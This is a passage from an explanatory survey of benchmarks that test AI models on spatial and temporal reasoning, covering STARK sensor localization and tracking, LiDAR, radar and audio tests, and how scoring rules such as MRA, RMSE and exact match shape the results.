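| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.1% | 77.7% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 69.1% | 77.2% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 46.7% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Human volunteers | 56.0% | 68.0% | 55.0% |
| Molmo2-8B (best open model), fixed frames | 17.1% | 16.2% | 19.0% |

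With tools, a model can choose which moments of a video to look at, crop a frame or zoom in. On the questions that Claude Opus 5 answered both with and without tools, it scored 19.8 points higher with them. Testing a model on a fixed set of frames can therefore understate what it can do with a video.

The small open models score low partly because the researchers removed questions that two such models could answer. Claude Opus 5 may have a slight advantage because it helped decide which answers were valid.

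### Three abilities in one average

To answer questions about a room's layout, a model has to combine changing views of objects that stay still. Once it has a good map of the room, it needs the order of the views only for questions about order of appearance. To follow motion, it has to track how positions change over time and account for the camera's movement. Ordering events may require no geometry, because a model that recognizes a bus and a prison only has to keep track of which appeared first.

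Some newer benchmarks deliberately combine these abilities. Sun and colleagues describe DSI-Bench, in which the observer and the objects both move, and UCS-Bench, in which a model must track where objects are relative to a moving user as the video continues. A wrong answer on such a test could come from a weakness in any of the abilities involved.

A benchmark's overall score can also depend mostly on one or two abilities, even if its name doesn't make this clear. Song, Xu and colleagues sorted the errors of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 76 benchmarks into 18 categories. On a typical benchmark, the two most common categories accounted for 71% of the classified errors. Counting ties, the most common category was fine-grained action on 27 benchmarks, spatial relations on 13 and the order of events on 7.

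The original TVBench results show that models with different abilities can have the same average score. The table compares two open models from 2024 on four of the ten tasks.

| TVBench task | Guessing | IXC-2.5-7B | Aria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two actions | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.1% |
| Order of two scenes | 50.0% | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| Direction of a moving object | 25.0% | 70.3% | 25.0% |
| Number of times an action is repeated | 25.0% | 32.1% | 58.4% |
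| Average of all ten tasks | 33.3% | 51.6% | 51.0% |

The average scores of Aria and IXC-2.5-7B differ by 0.6 points, and the two models were about equally good at putting events in order. But Aria performed at chance level when identifying which way objects moved, while IXC-2.5-7B was right 70.3% of the time.

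## Can models locate and track objects from sensor readings?

A model given a video has to estimate distances from the images, but robots, cars and phones often measure distances and directions with sensors and then work out positions from the measurements. Localization means estimating where an object is or when an event occurred, and tracking repeats this as the object moves.

Quan and colleagues built much of STARK around these two problems. The model receives the simulated readings as text.

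### What each sensor measures

Each localization item in STARK has one object and four sensors of the same kind, all at random positions on a grid of 10 by 10 units.

| Sensor | Reading | What one reading shows |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Distance to the object | The object is on a circle around the sensor |
| Bearing | Direction of the object | The object is on a line from the sensor |
| Range and bearing | Both | The object's position |
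| Proximity | Whether the object is within 4 units | The object is inside or outside a circle |
| Arrival time | When a sound or tremor reached the sensor | Nothing about position until compared with another sensor |

When sensors record arrival times, the model has to work out both where and when the event happened. In STARK's earthquake items, the wave travels at 5 km per second, so if it reaches one sensor 0.4 seconds before another, the earthquake was 2 km closer to the first. Several such differences give the location, and subtracting the wave's travel time to any sensor from its arrival time there gives the time of the earthquake.

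The program adds small errors to most of the readings. A range reading can be wrong by up to 1% of the distance, and a bearing by up to 1% of a full circle, or 3.6°. The bearing error matters more because, for an object 5 units away, it can shift the line to the object by about 0.31 units, while the range is off by at most 0.05 units.

### Finding a position from three distances

Suppose range sensors at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) read 5, 8.062 and 6.708. Each reading puts the object on a circle, and squaring the readings gives three equations:

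- x² + y² = 25
- (x − 10)² + y² = 65
- x² + (y − 10)² = 45

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the squared terms and leaves 20x − 100 = −40, so x = 3. Subtracting the third from the first leaves 20y − 100 = −20, so y = 4. The object is at (3, 4).

When the readings contain errors, the circles no longer meet at one point. A solver then estimates the position that best fits all the readings, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. It can solve the subtracted equations directly, or start from a guess and improve it step by step. The second method uses the distances themselves and is often more accurate, but a poor starting guess can lead to the wrong position.

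The layout of the sensors also affects how far a reading error moves the answer. If the second and third sensors move to (1, 0) and (0, 1), they read 4.472 and 4.243. The subtracted equations become 2x − 1 = 5 and 2y − 1 = 7, which again give (3, 4). If the first sensor then reads 5.05 instead of 5, an error of 1%, the answer moves to about (3.03, 4.03) with the original layout and about (3.25, 4.25) with the clustered sensors, which is ten times as far.

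This happens because circles around neighboring centers are almost parallel where they cross, so a small change in one radius moves the crossing point a long way. Engineers call this geometric dilution of precision. STARK places its sensors at random, so in some items they are badly clustered.

### Following a moving object

In STARK's tracking items, the object follows a path that combines up to three simple motions, such as a straight line, a circle and a spiral. The model receives the readings one time step at a time and gives a position after each. Sensors drop out at random, so at some steps only one reports. A single range reading leaves a circle of possible positions, and the model has to use the object's earlier movement to choose among them.

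The Kalman filter is the standard tool for locating and tracking objects from sensor readings. It keeps an estimate of an object's position and velocity, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step, it predicts the object's current position, then updates the estimate to a weighted average of the prediction and the new reading.

Suppose an object was at 4 metres and moving at 1 metre per second. After one second, the filter predicts 5 metres, but a sensor reads 5.6. If the variance (the average squared error) is 0.09 for the prediction and 0.03 for the sensor, the reading gets a weight of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75. The new estimate is 5 + 0.75 × (5.6 − 5) = 5.45 metres. If no reading arrives, the filter keeps its prediction and its variance grows.

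The ordinary Kalman filter assumes that readings change in proportion to position, but ranges and bearings do not. An extended Kalman filter handles them by treating the relationship between readings and position as a straight line near its current estimate. If that estimate is far from the truth, the approximation is poor and the next correction can increase the error.

### What does STARK ask?

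STARK has 26 tasks and 14,552 items in three tiers.

| Tier | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating states | 16 | Where is the object, given four distances? |
| Relating states | 3 | Did the object's time inside a region overlap a given period? |
| Using world knowledge | 7 | Driving at about 48 km/h, can I get from Los Angeles airport to Santa Monica Pier in 14 minutes? |

Besides localization and tracking, the first tier has four tasks on predicting or filling in the readings of a sensor network. These use synthetic temperatures and real traffic and air-quality data, including hourly pollution readings from Los Angeles during the January 2025 wildfires. The second tier uses the nine-intersection model and Allen's interval algebra, separately and together. The third tier combines questions about real landmarks with predictions of where a simulated person will go next.

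Quan and colleagues tested eight ordinary language models and three reasoning models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), all from 2025 or earlier. The main measure was root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value, so lower is better. The table shows RMSE in grid units for models that answered directly, without code.

| Sensor | Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
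|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Localization | 1.792 | 1.260 | 0.036 |
| Bearing | Localization | 2.993 | 0.610 | 0.126 |
| Range and bearing | Localization | 1.716 | 0.056 | 0.043 |
| Proximity | Localization | 1.140 | 0.915 | 1.283 |
| Arrival time | Localization | 2.336 | 1.902 | 0.177 |
| Range | Tracking | 2.825 | 2.909 | 0.669 |
| Bearing | Tracking | 2.991 | 1.793 | 0.580 |
| Range and bearing | Tracking | 2.605 | 0.659 | 0.113 |
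| Proximity | Tracking | 1.984 | 2.095 | 1.798 |
| Arrival time | Tracking | 3.917 | 4.204 | 1.052 |

A program that always answered (5, 5), the middle of the grid, would have a localization error of roughly 2.8. This assumes that the error is averaged over the two coordinates, which fits the one failure the paper works through. Compared with this baseline, GPT-4o got no useful information from the bearings. Its tracking errors were also mostly around this level, although that comparison is rougher because a moving object does not visit all parts of the grid equally.

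By contrast, o3's error on range localization is about as small as the errors in the readings allow. A published answer from o4-mini shows how a reasoning model can reach this accuracy. Without using code, the model wrote out the four circle equations, subtracted one from the others and solved the result by least squares, as in the example above.

The ordinary models did much better when a single sensor was enough. For example, if a sensor at (2, 1) measures a distance of 5 at 53.13° from the x-axis, the object is at (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5). GPT-4.5 was almost as accurate as o3 on these items, but GPT-4o struggled even with this single step of trigonometry.

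Reasoning barely helped with proximity sensors, and o3 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on localization. This is probably because the sensors provide too little information. Four yes-or-no readings narrow the object's position to a region, and no calculation can show where in that region it is.

Long reasoning made little difference to forecasting either. When models predicted a sensor network's next readings, o3 had a typical error of 9.2%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, had 7.0%. In one air-quality item, a sensor's reading jumped from 17.1 to 32.8 in an hour, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier values.

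On the second tier, the reasoning models made almost no mistakes. The gap between them and the other models narrowed on the third. For example, o3-mini got 20% wrong when predicting whether a person would visit a place, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got none wrong. The full o3 also got none wrong, which Quan and colleagues attributed to its size. This explanation is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, which the researchers inferred from prices.

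### Did the reasoning models beat standard algorithms?

For localization, Quan and colleagues compared the language models with solvers that minimize squared errors. The solvers generally did better, but o3 beat the solver when the sensors measured range. For tracking, extended Kalman filters beat most of the non-reasoning models, but the reasoning models often beat the filter when the sensors measured bearings.

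In one published example of tracking an object from bearings, the object started at (10, 10), and only one sensor reported at each of the first two steps. The filter was closer than o4-mini for three steps, but the filter's errors kept growing. At the fifth step, when three sensors reported, the filter put the object at (19.0, 13.4), about 11 units from the true position, while o4-mini put it at (8.94, 9.17), only 0.24 units away.

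o4-mini seems to have dropped its earlier estimates and worked from the new bearings alone, which the filter could not do. But an engineer would not normally leave a filter in this state. Waiting for two bearings before choosing a starting position, or restarting the filter when its estimate leaves the area, would probably have avoided the failure. The results therefore show that reasoning models can beat a simple filter with a poor starting position, which is much easier than beating a well-designed tracking system.

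### Why did code help localization but not tracking?

Quan and colleagues also gave five of the models a Python interpreter with numerical and geometry libraries. The table shows how this changed their error compared with answering directly.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range localization | −98.8% | −98.2% | −99.1% | −98.5% | −12.0% |
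| Bearing localization | −84.4% | −96.3% | −43.5% | −96.0% | −11.8% |
| Range tracking | +11.8% | −6.2% | +92.2% | −0.7% | +109.1% |
| Bearing tracking | +21.9% | −41.7% | +14.3% | −6.6% | +68.2% |
| Arrival-time tracking (position) | +320.2% | −59.4% | +505.9% | −57.3% | −5.3% |

Across five models, code reduced the error in 27 of 30 cases on the six localization tasks, but in only 13 of 30 on the six tracking tasks.

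Range localization suits code well because the model only has to recognize the problem and set it up. A standard library function then finds the two unknowns that best fit the four distances. Code improved o3-mini's results only slightly because its direct answers were already close to the limit set by the noise.

Tracking has no equally simple method. The program needs a model of how the object moves, a starting guess and a way to handle missing sensors. A bad choice at one step can cause errors in the steps that follow, and the program may not check whether the answer is sensible.

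In one published case, o4-mini had to locate a moving shooter from the times at which four microphones detected each shot. Its program searched for the position and firing time that best matched the readings, starting from the microphone that detected the shot first. This worked for the first two shots, but for the third the program returned (−12,246, 32,902) when the true position was (7.85, 9.69).

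The geometry of the problem makes this kind of failure possible. When a sound comes from very far away, moving its source even farther back and its firing time earlier to match hardly changes the arrival times. If a search heads in that direction, the fit barely changes and the search may never return.

A model that answers directly rarely gives a position thousands of units off the grid, so its errors are roughly bounded, unlike those of a program. Because RMSE squares each error, one extremely inaccurate answer can outweigh dozens of good ones.

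Quan and colleagues suggest adding rules that reject impossible answers and make the model try again. *SensorBench* (Ouyang, Quan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, supports this. It tested models that wrote code to process real sensor data, and prompts that told the models to check their own work gave the best results. The models did well on simple tasks but fell behind engineers when they had to combine several steps and choose settings.

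Writing code also lowered accuracy on questions that depended on knowledge of places. GPT-4o wrote programs to answer questions such as whether there was a hospital within 200 metres of a landmark, using an interpreter that had geometry libraries but no map. It got 52% of the yes/no answers wrong, about the same as guessing.

### How reliable are STARK's results?

STARK's sensors are simulated, and the model is given their exact positions. The area is flat and empty, and no range reading is more than 1% off. Real signals bounce off walls and pass through obstacles, which can make a distance reading far too long. STARK therefore shows that some models can do the geometry, but it doesn't show that they could locate objects using readings from a real building.

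To save money, Quan and colleagues tested models on only 1,315 of the 14,552 items (9%), an average of about 50 per task. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a gap as large as 1.792 against 0.036 is still meaningful.

At least two of the paper's printed examples have answers that do not match their sensor readings. In one, all four sensors place the object near (9.3, 0.9), but the printed answer is (1.26, 0.68). These mistakes were probably made in preparing the paper, because o3 could not have had an average error of 0.036 if many of the answers in the data were wrong.

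#### What trimming hides

The published averages leave out the most extreme results. Quan and colleagues say they removed the top and bottom 10% for the main results and 25% at each end for the comparison with code. This keeps a few absurd answers from dominating the average, but those answers may matter most for a robot.

The effect is clearest for GPT-4o on bearing localization. With 25% of results removed at each end, code cut its error by 84.4%. In a less heavily trimmed set of results, its error with code was 116.756 on a grid only 10 units wide. The typical program worked well but a few failed badly, so either figure alone would be misleading.

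Trimming makes less sense for true-or-false questions, because every answer is either right or wrong and there are no outliers. The paper also reports results for each of Allen's 13 relations, with nine items per relation, so readers can compare the scores before and after trimming.

| Model | Wrong answers out of 117 | Actual error rate | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.0% |
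| GPT-4o | 8 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 30.8% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58 | 49.6% | 52.3% |

The published figures match what remains after dropping the two best and two worst results for each relation, which removes 22% at each end rather than 10%. This removes both of GPT-4.1's mistakes, so a model with a published error of zero on STARK's true-or-false tasks may still have made mistakes. Mistral-7B benefits most because many of its mistakes were in relations where it made only one, two or three. The ranking of these four models stays the same.

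The breakdown also shows that GPT-4o made all eight of its mistakes on two relations, "is preceded by" and "is overlapped by". The prompt's definition of "is overlapped by" is garbled, which may have caused some of these mistakes.

There appear to be no published STARK scores for models released in 2026. NESL's *STARK Benchmark*, the code page from the lab that created the test, offers a small version with about 1,300 items and a full one with about 14,000. It lists the cost of running older models on the full version, including $759.80 for o3, but gives no results for newer ones. o3 was already near the noise limit on range localization in 2025, so testing current models on that task would probably reveal little. Tracking with missing sensors left more room for improvement.

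### Radar and LiDAR

Newer benchmarks use recordings from real sensors, though most ask for something simpler than a position.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure an object's distance, direction, and speed towards or away from the sensor. In *Can Language Models Understand mmWave Data?*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote such measurements out as text, with five numbers for each reflecting point, and asked models what a person in front of the radar was doing. GPT-5 had the best overall accuracy, 38.37%, when the prompt included solved examples and an instruction to write out its reasoning. Without either, it scored 26.63%.

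In one task, which is close to tracking, the model only has to say whether the person moved to a different place. Without examples, GPT-4o was right for 92.0% of the people who had moved and 4.0% of those who had not, so it almost always said that the person had moved. With solved examples and written reasoning, it scored 72.8% and 68.0%, so it was making some use of the readings.

LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Do LiDAR Language Models Really Understand Spatio-temporal Relationships?* (Yang, Akkoyun and colleagues, 2026) introduced LiDAR-Hallu, a set of 10,000 questions about 150 driving scenes. The questions ask what is present, where it is relative to the car, which object is closest, how an object moves over about four seconds, and when an event happens.

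Two versions of B4DL, a model built for LiDAR sequences, scored 36.65% and 36.21% overall. Always answering "no" to yes/no questions and "A" to multiple-choice questions would have scored 34.74%.

The models' answers to the motion questions show how little they were using the data. For 302 questions about whether an object had moved left or right relative to the car, the correct answer was "yes". Both models answered "no" to all of them. They still scored about 58% on sideways motion because "no" was the correct answer to the remaining questions.

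Yang and colleagues also asked the same question about pairs of scenes, chosen so that the right answer was "yes" for one scene and "no" for the other. B4DL answered 53.3% of the individual questions correctly, but got both right in only 43 of 348 pairs. This is strong evidence against these two models, but weaker evidence about language models in general, since both are built on Vicuna-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023.

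*Retrieve-to-Localize* (2026) has tasks closer to STARK's. Its SpatialLiDAR-QA benchmark requires models to give the coordinates of the nearest object of a given type. In harder items, models are given a reference object and a direction, or a chain of two directions, and must give the type and coordinates of the object found there.

### Sound

People locate sounds partly by comparing what reaches each ear. A language model can make this comparison only if it receives a recording's channels separately, and many models do not.

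*STAR-Bench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 recordings in which the right channel was the exact inverse of the left. People could still easily recognize the sounds, but the models consistently failed because their software averaged the two channels, which produced silence.

The same benchmark has 502 questions about the direction, relative position and movement of sounds. Guessing scores 33.3%, and people scored 73.7%. The best model, a small open one called MiDashengLM, scored 44.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.6%. Some models referred to a video that did not exist, perhaps because they had learned to answer spatial questions from pictures.

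In November 2026, *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (You, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpheraQA, a much larger test with 20,492 questions on simulated scenes and real recordings. Some questions require full coordinates or a path over time, and an answer counts as correct only if every part of it is close enough.

| Model | Audio received | Coordinates | Path over time | All questions |
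|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpheraAudio | All channels | 35.9% | 36.1% | 60.2% |
| Spatial-Omni-7B | All channels | 2.1% | 0.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One channel | 1.3% | 0.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini received only one channel, which contains almost no information about direction, so its scores on coordinates and paths do not show that it reasons badly about space. Spatial-Omni-7B received every channel and did hardly any better on these questions, so access to the data was not enough. SpheraAudio had an advantage because the same researchers trained it on simulated sound scenes, with worked solutions that spelled out the geometry.

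Sonic-Bench, from *SonicWorld* (2026), tests whether models can tell where one named sound among several is, how far away it is or which way it is moving at a given time.

### Motion sensors and time series

Phones and watches contain inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. In principle, a model could work out a path from their readings by adding up the accelerations to get speeds, and the speeds to get positions. But small errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute.

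The recent tests of language models on inertial data avoid this problem by having the model name an activity, such as walking. *SensingAgents* (2026) reports 79.5% accuracy on one such dataset for several language-model agents working together, over 50 percentage points more than a single agent. *Beyond Omni* (2026), which trains one model on several kinds of sensor, also uses activity recognition to test the model on inertial data. High scores on these tests would not show that a model can work out where someone has walked.

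Time series benchmarks test models on patterns in a sequence of readings, such as trends, unusual values and causes. Yin, Liu and Nan (2026) found in *MMTS-BENCH* that models did worse on questions about a short stretch of the data than about the whole series. That could be a problem for tracking, where each new reading matters. Models scored substantially higher when they wrote out their reasoning. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) automatically generated exams from health, finance and weather data and found that models also performed only to a limited degree on these.

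The ST-Bench test in *STReasoner* (2026) adds a spatial element by linking several time series in a network, so that a change at one point can affect another after a delay. The test provides the connections between points, so the model does not have to work out any positions.

### Combining different sensors

Real machines often combine sensors because each has different weaknesses. A camera shows what an object is but works poorly in the dark, while radar measures the object's distance and speed. Shin and colleagues compared radar with video and found that GPT-4o did better with video in ordinary rooms, and better with radar in the dark or when something blocked the view. But the models never received both together, so the test does not show whether they could have combined them.

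STARK does not test this either, since all the sensors in an item are the same kind. Its range-and-bearing items give two measurements, but both come from the same device.

The closest existing test seems to be NuScenes-QA (2024), which Yang and colleagues list as supplying both camera images and LiDAR. Its questions cover the presence, number, state and relative position of objects around a car, but do not require estimating a position from conflicting measurements. Of the two B4DL versions in LiDAR-Hallu, the one that also received a written summary of the car's speed and turning scored 0.4 points lower.

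## How much does the form of the answer change the result?

A benchmark can ask how far a chair is from a door in several answer modes, and each can hide different mistakes.

| Answer mode | Example answer | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | B, from options of 3, 5, 7 and 9 metres | Guessing, and help from the options |
| Free text | "About five metres, just past the table" | Mistakes by the grader |
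| Number | 5 | The size of the errors, depending on the scoring rule |
| Structured answer | Chair (1, 2), door (4, 6) | Which part was wrong, and by how much |

### Choosing an answer or writing one

*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) asks 1,400 questions about photographs of cluttered everyday scenes, each in two forms. The questions cover relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and 3D shape. The multiple-choice version has four options. In the open-ended version, the model writes its own answer, and another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, decides whether it is right.

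| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.57% | 64.93% | 22.6 |
| InternVL3.5-72B (best at multiple choice) | 54.93% | 23.36% | 31.6 |
| GPT-5-mini (best at open-ended) | 54.29% | 40.93% | 13.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.21% | 37.86% | 15.4 |
| SpaceOm (specialized for spatial questions) | 41.36% | 12.93% | 28.4 |

The scores of 25 models fell by an average of 23.0 points, and people's scores fell by about as much. The drop alone therefore does not show that the models were choosing options without understanding the picture.

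Guessing explains part of the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended scores. If every person or model that could not answer an open-ended question picked one of the four options at random, GPT-5-mini would rise from 40.93% to 55.7%, slightly above its actual multiple-choice score, so guessing could account for its whole difference. But people would rise only to 73.7%, well below their actual multiple-choice score of 87.57%, and InternVL3.5-72B would rise only to 42.5%, 12 points below its actual score.

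The options probably helped people and InternVL3.5-72B in other ways, by showing what kind of answer was needed and how precise it had to be, and by letting them rule out answers that didn't fit the picture. The grader may also have rejected some correct open answers. It agreed with the majority of human graders on 88.0% of the answers they checked, which is fairly good, but the 12% disagreement is large compared with the 3-point gap between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

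The answer format also changes the ranking. InternVL3.5-72B fell from first on multiple choice to 15th of 30 models on open answers, while GPT-5-mini rose from second to first.

Wasi and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on about 560 of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest rose by 11.0 points on multiple choice but only 1.1 points on open answers. This is weak evidence that the model mostly learned to choose among options, because its reported scores before training don't match the main results. They were 25.63% on multiple choice and 34.40% on open answers, compared with 41.43% and 12.93% in the main results, and the smaller test set cannot explain such a large difference.

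### How close is close enough?

Exact match gives credit only for an answer that is the same as the reference answer. If the true distance is 5 metres, it treats 4.9 metres and 50 metres as equally wrong. For this reason, Yang and colleagues introduced mean relative accuracy (MRA) for the numeric questions in VSI-Bench. It checks the estimate against ten limits on the relative error, from 50% down to 5%, and averages the passes:

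MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1[ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

Here ŷ is the estimate, y is the true value, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The table shows what happens when a model overestimates a distance by 1 metre.

| True distance | Estimate | Relative error | Limits passed | MRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 66.7% | None | 0 |
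| 3 m | 4 m | 33.3% | 50%, 45%, 40%, 35% | 0.4 |
| 8 m | 9 m | 12.5% | All except 10% and 5% | 0.8 |

The average score therefore depends on the mix of distances. If three quarters of the questions are about objects 1.5 metres apart and the rest about objects 8 metres apart, a model whose estimates are always 1 metre too high averages 0.2. With the proportions reversed, it averages 0.6.

This seems to have happened in practice. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt and corrected version of VSI-Bench, removed distance questions with answers below 1 metre and added more long distances. The change was meant to make the task harder, yet eight of the nine general-purpose models tested scored higher than on the original. The paper attributes this partly to MRA being stricter at short range and partly to modern models judging long distances well. For example, the absolute error of Qwen3-VL-32B grew noticeably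 only beyond 6 metres.

The most-frequent-answer baseline also rose by 8.1 points, from 32.0% on the original distance questions to 40.1% on the new ones. GPT-5.2 gained the same amount, from 33.4% to 41.5%. Gemini 3 Pro gained about twice as much, from 38.3% to 54.7%, so the mix of distances is probably not the only cause. The corrected answers may have contributed too.

*ReVSI* argues that heavy penalties for short-range errors can hide a model's real ability on harder, longer distances. Whether such penalties are a fault depends on how the model will be used. A 1-metre error matters little when describing a hall, but it would make a robot arm miss a cup 1.5 metres away.

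MRA also penalizes overestimates more than underestimates of the same ratio. If the true distance is 6 metres, an answer of 4 scores 0.4, but if the true distance is 4 metres, an answer of 6 scores 0. When the two distances are equally likely, answering 4 therefore scores higher on average. For small counts, MRA is almost as strict as exact match. If a room has two chairs, answers of one and three both score 0, while counting nine chairs instead of ten scores 0.8.

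### One bad answer in ten

STARK's main measure, root-mean-square error (RMSE), treats a 1-metre error the same at any distance. One very large error can dominate it, as in some of STARK's results with code. Suppose ten objects are each 5 metres away, and a model is off by 0.1 metres on nine and by 10 metres on the last. Its RMSE is about 3.2 metres, even though nine of the ten errors are only 0.1 metres.

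| Scoring rule | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | The model is always wrong |
| RMSE | 3.16 m | The model is usually far off |
| RMSE without the best and worst result | 0.10 m | The model is always close |
| MRA | 0.90 | The model is right nine times in ten |

MRA gives the fairest summary here, but it scores an error of 10 metres the same as one of 1,000 metres. The trimmed RMSE leaves out the bad answer, and some of STARK's published results left out bad answers in the same way.

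RMSE also keeps the units of the measurement, so it is hard to average across different quantities. Quan and colleagues therefore used a percentage version for predictions of sensor readings. MRA has no units, so VSI-Bench can average scores across answers given as counts, metres and square metres.

MRA is still in use. *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score single-number answers in a test of how well models reason about blurred, dark or otherwise degraded images. Some questions ask for an object's width, length and height. The model must list the three numbers in ascending order, and each contributes to the score. Sorting the numbers makes the lists easy to compare, but a model that mistakes an object's height for its width loses no points for the mistake.

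### Near misses in time

Percentage errors do not work for calendar years. If the correct answer is 2009, any year from 1909 to 2109 would get full marks under mean relative accuracy (MRA), because 100 years is less than 5% of 2009. Most benchmarks instead use exact match for answers about time, which gives no credit to an answer that is off by only one year.

*Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) illustrates a weakness of exact-match scoring with two questions. One asks how many hours before an anaesthetic a patient should stop taking a certain drug, and the other asks for the time difference between two people. The first model answers the drug question correctly but is 2 hours off on the time difference. The second gets the time difference right but answers 24 hours instead of 8 on the drug question. Exact match gives both models 50%, although a 16-hour error in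 a medical instruction is much more serious than a 2-hour error in a time difference.

To measure the size of such errors, the researchers collected 3,434 questions with numeric answers from Test of Time and TempTabQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. They tested six open models with two measures from forecasting. The first, symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), is the average of this quantity over all answers:

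100% × |ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|)

Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) measures how far a numerical answer is from the correct one, from 0% for a correct answer to 100%. Some models with only about 20% exact match had an sMAPE of about 20%, the same as answering 6 on every question when the correct answer is 4. Their answers were usually wrong but often not wildly so.

The order of the models also changed at the top. Llama-3.3-70B had the best exact-match score, but Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest sMAPE. Llama made some very large errors, such as calculating that the Ingenuity helicopter took 0.057 days to reach Mars, when the reference answer was 418. Overall, however, the two measures ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations of −0.82 and −0.92 on the two sets of questions. (The correlations are negative because a low sMAPE is good.)

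The second measure, mean absolute scaled error (MASE), compares each error with how much the correct answers vary. It works for dates, and a nine-year error about a racing driver's first championship counts as serious because sporting careers are short. MASE ranked the models quite differently, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from last on exact match to second. Abbood and colleagues suspect that the other companies' use of synthetic training data made their models worse at judging which dates are plausible, but they did not test this. The ranking may also depend on how the measure is calculated. The formula printed in the paper divides each error by the distance between the correct answer to that question and the average, so an error on a typical answer can count much more than the same error on an unusual one.

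The most common mistake was being off by one, which made up 49.49% of the errors on TempTabQA and 11.62% on Test of Time. Some of these answers may not be wrong. A person born in 1980 could be 39 or 40 in 2020, depending on the date, but the answer key accepts only one. On Test of Time, off-by-one errors were especially common in questions about durations and in trick questions, where it can be unclear whether to count the first or last day. They were rare in questions about time zones, which have no such ambiguity.

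### Several counts at once

Benchmarks often give credit for a structured answer only if every part is right. One objection is that this punishes small slips too harshly. If a model has to give 12 counts and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 12 right only 54% of the time. At 80% per count, this falls to 7%.

BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, produced a score very close to that. It shows models objects made of 10 to 15 colored cubes, each object seen from two opposite sides. One of its 13 tasks is to count the cubes of each color, and every count has to be right. People scored 93.3%, while the best of 16 models, Gemma4-31B, scored 7.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.0% and GPT-5 scored 3.0%. The human figure is based on 30 volunteers who answered one question each, but even the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval is 78.7%.

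On tasks with a single answer, the gap between models and people was much smaller or reversed. The best model scored 70.0% at counting the different colors in an object, and people scored 83.3%. At deciding whether an object would fit in a container, models scored 91.6% and people scored 73.3%.

BedBench answers the objection by examining each color's count separately. Without long reasoning, the 12 open models gave the exact count for only 32.5% of the colors present. Across all 12 colors, their average error was 0.80 blocks, worse than the 0.69 blocks from always giving each color's average count. Accepting any answer in which every count was within one block raised average accuracy from 0.7% to only 20.9%.

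This is good evidence that most of the models were making more than occasional slips, but it is less conclusive for the strongest ones. Gemma4-31B was off by only 0.41 blocks on average and gave the exact count for 53.6% of the colors present, so exact-match scoring partly understates what it could do.

The length of the answer was not the main problem either. When the researchers asked about each color in a separate question and combined the 12 answers, accuracy on the colors that were present rose only from 32.5% to 33.2%. But the models reported blocks for about half of the absent colors, up from 22%, and none of the combined answers was completely right. Long reasoning raised the average score on the full task only from 0.7% to 1.0%.

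#### The same blocks, laid flat

The researchers redrew the same blocks as separate flat tiles to test whether the 3D view was the difficulty. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. In most of its remaining wrong answers, the only error was one gold block reported as yellow. When gold and yellow counted as one color, the model scored 89.8% with the flat tiles and 6.0% with the 3D objects.

The flat version supports both sides of the argument about exact match. Exact match made a model that counted tiles very well look only half competent, because the model confused two similar colors. But that confusion explains almost none of the failure in 3D. Switching to flat tiles removed hidden surfaces, the need to combine two views, and the 3D layout all at once, so the test does not show which of these mattered most.

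#### Training on the counts

Training on 800 similar objects raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the original 3D task from 3.0% to 68.6%. The researchers then asked the trained model which colors were the most common, a question whose answer follows directly from the counts.

| What the trained model received | Correct about the most common colors |
|---|---|
| The images | 35.0% |
| Its own counts, written as text | 74.2% |
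| The correct counts, written as text | 99.0% |

Even for objects where all its counts were correct, the model named the most common colors correctly only 40.8% of the time from the images. When given those same counts as text, it was right 99.4% of the time. It could find the largest number in a list, but usually failed at the equivalent task with images. A benchmark that tested only the counts would have missed this failure.

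The inconsistency was present before training, when the model's answers about the most common colors agreed with its own counts for 23.8% of objects. Training raised this to 36.8%. Across the 12 open models, the stated total number of blocks matched the sum of the model's own color counts for only 4.0% of objects, no more often than chance.

#### Were the counts there all along?

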